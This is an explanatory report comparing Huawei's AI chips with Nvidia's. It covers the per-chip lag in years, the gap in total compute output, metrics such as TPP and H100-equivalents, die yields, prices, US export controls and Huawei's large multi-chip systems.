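# China's AI chip lag and its total AI compute gap with the United States

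## The two gaps and the units used to measure them

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, where companies led by Huawei have been building substitutes. People use "the chip gap" for both China's lag in chip technology and the difference in the total computing power of the chips each country's companies produce. The research group Epoch AI put Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2026. In the same report, it estimated that all the AI chips Huawei makes that year will add up to less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

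Knowing one gap is not enough to calculate the other. The lag is the time between Nvidia first shipping a chip of a given performance and Huawei doing the same, so it would not change whether Huawei made ten thousand such chips or ten million. Nor does the lag determine how many times weaker Huawei's best chip is than Nvidia's, because that depends on how fast Nvidia's chips improve. A four-year lag is a factor of four if performance doubles every two years, and a factor of about six if it doubles every eighteen months.

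Total output brings in quantity, through a simple identity:

compute output = number of chips × performance per chip

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. On paper, the average Huawei chip is also only about a seventh as powerful as the average Nvidia chip. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two ratios in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and get a gap of roughly 25 times in total compute. If Huawei caught up completely on quality, so that each of its 1.5 million chips equalled Nvidia's average, the lag in years would vanish, but Huawei would still produce only a quarter of Nvidia's compute. If Huawei instead made 39 million of its current chips a year, it would match Nvidia's total compute but remain years behind in chip quality.

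Both figures compare Huawei with Nvidia. Epoch AI treats Huawei as a proxy for China, which leaves out smaller Chinese chip designers, and counting only Nvidia on the US side leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

The identity also describes peak performance, the rate a chip could reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. Real workloads reach a fraction of that rate, called the utilisation, which would have to be included as a third factor to measure useful compute. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which Nvidia's H100 reached 700 to 750 trillion operations per second, against a theoretical 989 trillion, on large matrix multiplications, the task such chips are best at. A whole training run achieves less because chips have to wait for memory and for messages from other chips.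 Epoch AI thinks Huawei currently loses more performance this way than Nvidia does because its software is less mature, so the real gap is probably somewhat wider than the gap in peak performance.

### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can refer to a die or a package. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished device, which contains one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, and usually memory beside them. Analysts who count chips normally count packages. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in a package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has one logic die, while the next generation, Blackwell, joins two.

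The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed next to the logic die and joined to it by thousands of very short connections. It holds the numbers that make up a model and feeds them to the arithmetic units, which sit idle when the numbers arrive too slowly. The H100 has five HBM stacks. Its successor, the H200, has the same logic die but six stacks of a more advanced kind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, attributes the H200's better performance at running models to that memory.

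A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" no longer correspond to any particular length on the die, but they indicate how densely a factory can pack transistors. The process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures. China's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

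Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its logic dies. SK Hynix, in South Korea, supplies it with HBM, as do Samsung and Micron. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series, the country's leading AI chips, and Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, designs a competing line called Siyuan. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes other firms' designs), produces dies for both. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

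Unless the Commerce Department grants a licence, US export controls block China from buying AI chips above set performance limits and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Since the turn of 2025, the controls have also covered HBM. Together with Taiwan's rules, they stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for mainland Chinese companies, which leaves Huawei dependent on SMIC.

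### Number formats, TPP and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it works on. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so designers let the hardware use shorter numbers of 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or, on the newest chips, 4 bits (FP4). Halving the length typically doubles the number of operations per second. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at FP16 and 1,979 trillion at FP8.

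The H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2023), lists 1,979 and 3,958 instead of these rates. Its larger figures assume sparse data, in which zeros fall in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. Nvidia describes this feature as doubling the standard rate. Most data does not have the pattern, so analysts use the standard, or dense, rate. The figure 1,979 is therefore both the H100's sparse rate at FP16 and its dense rate at FP8, which makes the two easy to confuse.

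To put chips with different formats on one scale, US regulators multiply speed by length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the legal definition of total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, the step D = A × B + C that matrix arithmetic repeats over and over. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so that 2 × MacTOPS is just the rate on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Regulators add up all the processing units on the chip, use dense rates, and take whichever format scores highest. For the H100:

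TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At FP16 the result is the same, since 989 × 16 is also about 15,800.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China once its TPP reaches 4,800, which takes 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. A chip with a lower TPP can also need a licence if its performance per square millimetre of die is high enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth condition accounts for memory, which TPP does not measure. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 despite its better memory.

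Analysts who add up the output of whole companies mostly use the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100-equivalents per chip = the chip's dense throughput ÷ an H100's dense throughput in the same format

Epoch AI calculates how many H100-equivalents a chip is worth by dividing its FP8 rate by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 rate by the H100's FP16 rate of 989 trillion. B300-equivalents work the same way, but the comparison is with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip from 2025.

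The table below applies both measures to four chips, using rates from Epoch AI and from Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | Dense throughput, trillion operations per second | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 | H100-equivalents at FP8 or FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at FP8 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at FP4; 2,500 at FP16 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 2.53 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 at FP16 | 12,480 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
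| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 at FP4; 1,000 at FP8 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The identity also works for a mix of products if the number of each type is multiplied by that type's score and the results are added. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026. About 1.07 million are Ascend 950s, equivalent to roughly 540,000 H100e, and 430,000 are older 910Cs, equivalent to 340,000, for a total of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100e, an average of 3.9 each.

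The older Ascend chip rates higher on this scale than the newer one. Huawei shrank the two logic dies in each package from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's. Because newer Chinese chips do not always rate higher, a forecast that multiplies next year's unit count by last year's chip performance can be too high or too low.

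The throughput of some Chinese chips is uncertain. Epoch AI found reports that Cambricon's Siyuan 590 performs 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which would make its TPP about 4,100. The brokerage Bernstein gives a TPP of 4,493, and a slide reportedly from a Cambricon co-founder's keynote gives an FP16 rate that implies 5,520. The highest figure is about a third above the lowest, and estimating how many chips Cambricon sold adds further uncertainty.

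### Where comparisons go wrong

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He was counting dies. Each package contains two dies, so this was 3 million chips in the usual sense, as Epoch AI points out. Multiplying the 6 million by the performance of a full package doubles the estimate of Nvidia's output. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages, at least in naming its racks. It announced the Rubin rack as the NVL144 and later renamed it the NVL72, with the same 72 packages inside. Confusing dies with packages can inflate Chinese figures as well. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend logic dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. Each 910C needs two, so 2 million dies are enough for a million 910Cs at most, and fewer after losses in packaging.

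Number formats cause subtler problems, because more than one ratio between two chips can be defensible. A B300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s at FP16 and 3.4 by TPP. Dividing its FP4 rate by the H100's FP8 rate gives 6.8, which is wrong as a comparison at the same precision. Either column of the table is valid, as long as a total uses the same column for every chip.

The choice of number format can also distort a trend. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the best Nvidia chip was about 3 times as fast as the best Chinese one. A little over a year later, Epoch AI put the figure at 6.75. Part of the increase comes from the change of format, because the earlier comparison was at FP16 and the later one at FP4, where the B300 is unusually strong. Using the H100-equivalents in the last column of the table, the later figure is about 5. Some of the widening is real, because the Ascend 950 is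 a smaller chip than the 910C it followed.

The choice of number format also affects estimates of national totals. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China. The whole range comes from whether Blackwell chips are counted at FP8 or FP4. Which end matters more depends on the format developers use to train and run their models.

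A year's output is also a flow, while the compute installed in a country is a stock that builds up over several years, since AI chips probably last three to six. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The 880,000 expected for 2026 exceeds the total for those two years, and when production grows this fast, it is easy to mistake one year's output for the whole stock.

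China's stock also includes many chips that China did not make. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached the country legally in 2024 alone, most of them versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. Huawei's share of under 4 percent, measured against Nvidia's yearly production, is therefore not a measure of China's share of the world's installed compute. It is also not comparable with the 7 percent in Cottier (2026), *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. That figure compares the capacity of one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, rather than Huawei's yearly chip production with Nvidia's.

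## How many years a Chinese AI chip trails Nvidia

The per-chip lag is the time between Nvidia first shipping a chip with a given performance and a Chinese company doing the same, so announcements do not count. In 2022 the Shanghai start-up Biren unveiled the BR100, with a stated performance of 1,024 trillion FP16 operations per second, slightly more than the 989 trillion of Nvidia's H100 from the same year. Counting that announcement would have put the lag at zero. But Biren never mass-produced the chip because, as Blablová and Rahman note, export restrictions cut the company off from TSMC's wafers.

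The leader's rate of improvement connects the lag to the ratio between the two companies' best chips. Suppose the leader's best chip gets faster by a factor g every year, and the follower's best chip today equals the one the leader shipped L years ago. The leader has had L years to improve on that chip, so:

ratio = g^L

With a lag of four years and g = 1.4, the leader's best chip is 1.4^4, or about 3.8, times as fast as the follower's. If the leader then speeds up to g = 2 and the follower still matches every chip exactly four years late, the lag stays the same but the ratio rises to 5.5 after one year, 7.8 after two, 11 after three, and 16 from the fourth year on.

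Solving the formula for the lag gives L = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(g). A fivefold gap means a lag of 4.8 years if g is 1.4 but only 2.3 years if g is 2, so calculating a lag from a ratio requires knowing the leader's rate of improvement, g.

Nvidia's annual growth rate, g, depends on the number format. From the H100 in late 2022 to the B300 in 2025, throughput grew about 36 percent a year at FP16. It grew about 90 percent a year in the fastest format each chip supports, which is FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on the B300. Rubin, which follows the B300, reaches about 35,000 trillion operations per second at FP4. With Rubin included, throughput in the fastest format has slightly more than doubled each year on average since the H100.

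Epoch AI can therefore expect Nvidia's lead at FP4 to grow from 6.75-fold to about 17.5-fold in 2027 while still estimating a steady lag of three to four years. With an annual growth factor (g) of 2.05, a four-year lag corresponds to a ratio of 17.7. The 17.5-fold figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Against the Ascend 960DT, which has twice the throughput and is now planned for early 2027, the ratio would be about 9. Ratios jump whenever either company releases a chip, so they are a poor guide to the underlying trend over periods of a year or so.

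### The chips side by side

Eric Xu (2025) presented the main specifications of Huawei's coming chips and a roadmap to 2028 in the September 2025 speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The Ascend 950 comes as two chips with the same logic dies but different memory: the 950PR, for the early stage of answering a prompt, and the 950DT, for training and generating text. *Ascend 910*, a reference page, gives more exact rates from Huawei's white paper on the 950. The table uses the best version of each chip. Throughput is in trillions of dense operations per second, and a dash means that the chip lacks the format or that there is no comparable figure.

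| Chip | First shipment | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | late 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 13,500 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | – | – | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |
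| Huawei Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 780 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | second half of 2026 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 8 to 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | late 2028 (planned) | – | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 | 14.4 |

A few of Nvidia's rates are calculated from other figures. The FP8 rates of the B200 and B300 are taken as double their FP16 rates, the B200's FP4 rate as double its FP8 rate, and Rubin's FP4 rate as 17.5 times the Ascend 950's. Xu promised that the 960 would have twice the 950's bandwidth, which would be 8 TB/s, but Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 9.6 TB/s. Xu also announced the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), Huawei now plans a 960DT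 for the first quarter and a 960PR for the third.

Many of the 950 chips that Huawei sells fall short of the headline rates of 1,000 trillion operations per second at FP8 and 2,000 trillion at FP4. The full design has 36 cores, and Huawei offers the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of them working. The best 950PR has 32, so no version of that chip reaches the headline rates. The Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, uses the 28-core version. Huawei's product page lists a total for the server that works out to about 800 trillion operations per second at FP8 for each chip, with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. The better dies seem to go into Huawei's largest systems, since Huawei rates a cluster of 1,024 950DTs at up to a million trillion operations per second, or nearly the full FP8 headline rate for each chip.

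Huawei and Nvidia also count operations differently, though the difference is too small to change any conclusion about the lag. Huawei's white paper adds the output of the 950's matrix units to that of its vector units, which handle simpler operations on lists of numbers, while Nvidia's figures cover only the matrix units. Because the matrix units run twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16 and four times as fast at FP4, the split can be calculated from the three published rates for the best 950DT. At FP16, about 487 trillion operations per second come from the matrix units and 60 trillion from the vector units. Counting only the matrix units, the chip does about 974 trillion operations per second at FP8, which is 49 percent of an H100's rate instead of 52 percent.

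### Dating the Ascend 950DT

Of Huawei's current chips, the 950DT is the fairest comparison to Nvidia's flagships. Huawei planned it for the fourth quarter of 2026, though WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that it would reach Huawei's cloud service sooner. The performance of Nvidia's chips rises in steps, so a Huawei chip rarely equals an Nvidia chip exactly. The table below places the 950DT between the best earlier Nvidia chip that falls short of it and the first that equals or beats it. The A100 is the H100's predecessor.

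| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia chip just below | Nvidia chip just above | Lag in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 throughput | 547 | A100, 312 (2020) | H100, 989 (2022) | 4 to 6 years |
| FP8 throughput | 1,034 | none (the A100 lacks FP8) | H100, 1,979 (2022) | at least 4 years |
| Throughput in the fastest format | 2,007 (FP4) | H100, 1,979 (FP8, 2022) | B200, 9,000 (FP4, 2024) | close to 4 years |
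| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4 | H100, 3.35 (2022) | H200, 4.8 (2024) | 2 to 4 years |
| Memory, GB | 144 | H200, 141 (2024) | B200, 192 (2024) | about 2 years |

At FP8, the 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022, so it is more than four years behind. The exact FP8 lag is hard to determine because no earlier Nvidia chip supported the format. At FP16, the 950DT's speed is about halfway between the A100's and the H100's on a logarithmic scale, which suggests a lag of roughly five years. Its memory bandwidth is about halfway between the H100's and the H200's, which suggests a lag of roughly three years.

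Huawei's 950DT performs as many operations per second at FP4 as Nvidia's H100 does at FP8, which helps Huawei with developers who can run their models at four-bit precision. Huawei added FP4 hardware within about a year and a half of Nvidia, but added FP8 more than three years after Nvidia did. Huawei therefore trails Nvidia by much less time in number formats than in throughput.

Huawei's 960DT should be the first to match the H100's throughput almost exactly, with a planned 2,000 trillion operations per second at FP8. If it ships in the first quarter of 2027, the lag at that level of performance will be a little over four years. It would have been five years on Huawei's original date. The 960DT would also equal or beat the bandwidth of the B200 from late 2024, a lag of little more than two years.

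Huawei's first Ascend 910, released in 2019, performed 256 trillion operations per second at FP16, about twice the rate of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100. Nvidia overtook it with the A100 in 2020, and in the same year the US government barred TSMC, which had made the 910's dies, from producing Huawei's chips, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei's later flagships have all fallen between the A100 and the H100 at FP16, with 376 trillion operations per second for the 910B, 780 trillion for the 910C and 547 trillion for the latest, the 950DT. Because Huawei has stayed between the same two Nvidia chips for four years, its lag has grown by nearly a year each year.

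The 910C may not have been a fully Chinese product. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) describes it as two 910Bs in one package. *Ascend 910* attributes the 910C's dies to SMIC, but Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire suspects that few or none of the 910B and 910C dies came from SMIC. If he is right, the 910C made Chinese manufacturing look better than it was, and part of the drop in throughput from the 910C to the 950 came from a change of factory.

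The 950DT's disadvantage against Nvidia's B300 also varies by measure. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast at FP4, about 5 times at FP8 and 4.6 times at FP16, and it has twice the memory and twice the bandwidth. The gap is widest at FP4 because the B300 is 5.4 times as fast at FP4 as at FP16, more than the four times it would be if speed doubled with each halving of number length. For training at 8 or 16 bits, the relevant gap is about fivefold.

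### Why Huawei made a smaller chip with slower memory

The older 910C reads its memory at 3.2 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 950PR reads at only 1.6 TB/s, the level of the A100 from 2020. Xu calls the 950PR's memory a proprietary, low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, rather than HBM. In a purported photograph of the package, the modules that look like memory sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. HBM was scarce in China when the 950PR went into production at the start of 2026, which gave Huawei a reason to avoid it.

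Slow memory holds back a language model more when it writes an answer than when it processes the prompt. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. The chip uses each number it fetches from memory for thousands of words, so its arithmetic speed is the limit. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's numbers again for every token. If those numbers fill 100 GB, a chip with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth can read them 16 times a second, so it can give a single user at most 16 tokens a second. A chip with 4 TB/s can give at most 40. Techniques that produce several tokens per reading can raise these limits.

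Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and keeps its better memory for the 950DT. Nvidia makes a similar compromise in a lesser product, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which has the same bandwidth as the 950PR and about the same FP4 throughput.

The 950DT has high memory bandwidth relative to its modest arithmetic throughput. At FP8 it can do about 260 operations for each byte it reads, compared with about 590 for the H100 and 625 for the B300. During decode, the Nvidia chips' arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data, so the 950DT should come closer to the Nvidia chips in decode speed than its arithmetic throughput suggests.

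The 950's throughput is low partly because its logic dies are smaller than the 910C's, a size Huawei probably chose for better yield. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−D × A), where D is defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI illustrates how fast yields fall as dies get larger by supposing that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At that defect density, about 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35 percent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies.

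A wafer also has room for more of the smaller 950 dies, so it would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones. A 950 has 0.64 times the TPP of a 910C, so a wafer of 950s would provide about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. The real yields are unknown, and a company can rescue some defective dies by switching off the faulty cores, which is presumably one reason for the 32-core and 28-core versions. But even with no defects, the 950 would provide slightly more computing power per wafer because it has a little more throughput per square millimetre. By this estimate, the design that lengthened Huawei's per-chip lag also increased the compute it can get from SMIC's wafers.

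Huawei had made a similar choice with the 910B. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the chip had fewer active cores than the original 910, probably because SMIC had poor yields or limited capacity.

Transistor density also matters. SMIC's process fits about half as many transistors on a square millimetre as the TSMC process for Rubin, the B300's successor. The B300 uses an older TSMC process, so its density advantage is smaller. Its two logic dies are close to the maximum size, which gives it roughly twice the 950's silicon area. After accounting for area, density, clock speed, electrical power and the design of the arithmetic units together explain the remaining performance gap of about 2.5 times at FP8, or 3.4 times at FP4.

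The H100 is about twice as fast as the 950 at FP8, even though its single die has about the same area as the 950's two combined, so size doesn't explain this gap. Huawei gave up some peak throughput to make the 950 easier to use. It devoted a larger share of the chip's area to vector processing and added hardware for SIMT, the programming model on which Nvidia's software is built. Earlier Ascend chips lacked this hardware, which made them hard to program and incompatible with code for Nvidia's chips.

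### Price-performance

Nvidia's advantage is smaller per dollar, because the Ascend chips are cheaper. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 0.34 trillion operations per second per dollar at FP4 and the 950DT provides 0.10, about a 3.4-fold gap. At FP8 the gap would be 2.5-fold. The two chips are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, since the B300 has twice the bandwidth at twice the price.

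The 950DT's price is a guess, supported in part by the price of a complete system with 384 Ascend 910Cs. *Ascend 910* puts that system at $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the network and other equipment. The 950DT would have to sell for about $6,000 to match the B300 in FP4 throughput per dollar, and about $8,000 to match it in FP8. The assumed price is unlikely to be that far off, so Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar looks solid. The tie in bandwidth per dollar is less secure, because the 950DT would fall behind if it sold for $25,000.

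Huawei's chips used to compare better with Nvidia's on throughput per dollar. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's 910B, at around $16,000, matched Nvidia's H100 in FP16 throughput per dollar at the H100's original retail price of $44,000. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 now delivers 2.3 times the FP16 throughput per dollar of Huawei's 950DT.

These figures show how much more a Chinese company pays for the same peak compute if it has to buy from Huawei. The company can't buy the B300 instead, because that chip is far above the performance limit for chips that American companies might be allowed to sell to China. The prices also don't show what the chips cost to make, because Nvidia earns large margins and SMIC, according to Blablová and Rahman, needs state support to bear the cost of its low yields.

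### What people mean when they state the lag

The 950DT is about two years behind Nvidia in memory capacity, its best measure, and at least twice as far behind in throughput. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" and, that September, "nanoseconds behind". Those remarks are wrong as a description of the chips on sale, but Huang was making a looser point about China's engineers and its ability to compete. The Ascend 910 of 2019 is better evidence for that point than any chip since.

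Huang also had a commercial interest in saying that China is nearly level, because if it is, export controls cost Nvidia sales and gain the United States little. Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90 percent before the controls, and in May 2025 Huang said it had dropped to 50 percent. He personally lobbied President Trump to let Nvidia sell more there, warning of a $5.5 billion loss.

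McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used a ratio to argue the opposite. In December 2025, just after the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales, he calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's by TPP, and that the gap would reach seventeen times by late 2027. He concluded that the controls were working and should stay. The fivefold figure fits the table reasonably well, since at the rates used here the B300 has 4.3 times the TPP of the 910C, which was still Huawei's best chip by that measure. He made his forecast before Huawei brought the 960DT forward. Ratios suit his case because they grow when Nvidia improves faster, even if the lag in years stays the same.

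Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's individual chips were one generation behind American ones. Nvidia introduces a new generation about every two years: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Blackwell was current when Ren spoke, and Huawei's 910C had 79 percent of the throughput of an H100, from the previous generation, so he was roughly right on paper. In use, however, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of the H100's performance.

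The statement has since become outdated. Rubin is now two generations past Hopper, and the 950DT has half the throughput of Hopper's first chip. Admitting to a weaker chip does Huawei little harm, because it mainly wants to sell large systems that join many chips. In his speech, Xu made the same admission about manufacturing and claimed that Huawei's next system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's.

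Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years is the only one of these based on comparing chips' release dates. Epoch AI sells no chips, though its report attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls. The four-year figure comes from peak throughput, both today, comparing Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's H100, and in late 2028, when Huawei's 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. For today's chips, four years is a minimum because the 950DT has only half the H100's throughput. Three years is a fair figure for memory bandwidth. The lag is best estimated at four to five years for training a large model on Huawei's chips, and about three for serving a finished model, where bandwidth often limits speed.

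Epoch AI's view has changed since July 2025, when Blablová and Rahman wrote that Chinese hardware was closing the gap. Memory bandwidth on Chinese chips had grown 24 percent a year since 2017, against 13 percent elsewhere. They thought the next generation could reach parity if that trend continued, but warned that the controls on HBM stood in the way. That generation has now arrived, and the 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth, while the 950PR has a fifth.

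## Joining many weaker chips into one system

A large AI model runs on many chips at once, so a company with weaker chips can try to make up the difference by connecting more of them, as Huawei is doing. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks system design and software are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. Connecting more chips is difficult because chips working on the same model constantly exchange intermediate results and sit idle when those results arrive late.

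Nvidia and Huawei both use a very fast network to carry the heaviest traffic within a limited group of chips, called a scale-up domain. Slower networks connect the domains. Nvidia's domain is a single rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, is a domain of 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with copper cables inside the racks and optical links between them.

The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s. The link speeds come from Epoch AI, and each total is the rate per chip times the number of chips.

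| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| FP16 throughput per chip, trillion operations per second | 780 | 2,250 | 0.35 |
| Total FP16 throughput, quadrillion operations per second | 300 | 162 | 1.8 |
| Total memory, TB | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Total memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link bandwidth per chip, TB/s in each direction | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

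Each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as Nvidia's, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, so its peak speed is 1.8 times as high. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a lower figure for CloudMatrix, 230 quadrillion operations per second, which would cut the lead to 1.4 times. The lead also depends on the number format. The 910C's fastest format is 8-bit integers, at about 1,500 trillion operations per second. That gives CloudMatrix a total of about 580 quadrillion, less than the 648 quadrillion Nvidia's rack reaches at FP4.

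Connecting chips does not increase a country's total compute. Each chip Huawei puts in one CloudMatrix is unavailable for another, and two Nvidia racks with 72 chips each have more peak FP16 throughput than a CloudMatrix with 384. However, data moving between the two racks has to use a network that provides only 100 GB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside a rack. Connecting more chips at high speed, as CloudMatrix does, is therefore useful for work that needs more than 72 chips to communicate quickly.

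Huawei said customers had more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C "supernodes" by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, 1,000 of them add up to about 300,000 H100e, or a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

### Non-blocking and hierarchical networks

In a non-blocking network, all chips can send data to any other chip at full rate simultaneously, as long as no two send to the same one. A full-speed link between every pair of chips would achieve this, but 384 chips would need 73,536 links. A network built with switches, which forward each message towards its destination, needs far fewer.

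*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei joins 384 AI chips into one system. The system has 48 servers, each with eight AI chips and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links to a second layer of switches, which fill four separate racks. Together, a server's links to the second layer can carry everything its eight AI chips can send, so data does not queue on the way out. Each second-layer switch has 48 ports, one for each server. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server, and latency is less than a microsecond higher.

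With 48 servers, those ports are all in use. To connect 8,192 chips without blocking, Huawei would need a third layer of switches. Each second-layer switch would have to use half its ports for links to the third layer, leaving half for links from the servers. For every AI chip, the system would need three times as many switch chips outside the servers and twice as many long links. The Ascend 950 also sends data 2.5 times as fast as the 910C, so the system would need faster links or even more of them.

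A non-blocking network is possible in principle, but it would be expensive and unreliable. In *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would account for 67 percent of the cost of a large system, compared with 20 percent for their hierarchical design. In a cluster of about 8,000 chips, they expect the non-blocking network to fail every 14 hours and theirs to fail every 98 hours, mainly because theirs uses far fewer optical parts.

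UB-Mesh is the basis of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips. In the published design, each board holds eight chips, all linked directly to one another. A rack holds eight boards, and each chip also has a direct link to one chip on each of the other seven boards, so it connects directly to 14 of the 63 other chips in its rack. Sixteen racks, arranged in a four-by-four grid, form a pod of 1,024 chips. Each rack connects directly to the others in its row and column. A layer of switches then joins eight pods.

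Epoch AI puts the Atlas 950's link bandwidth at 1 TB/s per chip, slightly more than the 0.9 TB/s of Nvidia's Blackwell rack. But Huawei's figure is the total rate at which a chip can send data into the network over all its links, whereas a Blackwell chip can send its full 0.9 TB/s to any other chip in the rack, even while the other 71 do the same.

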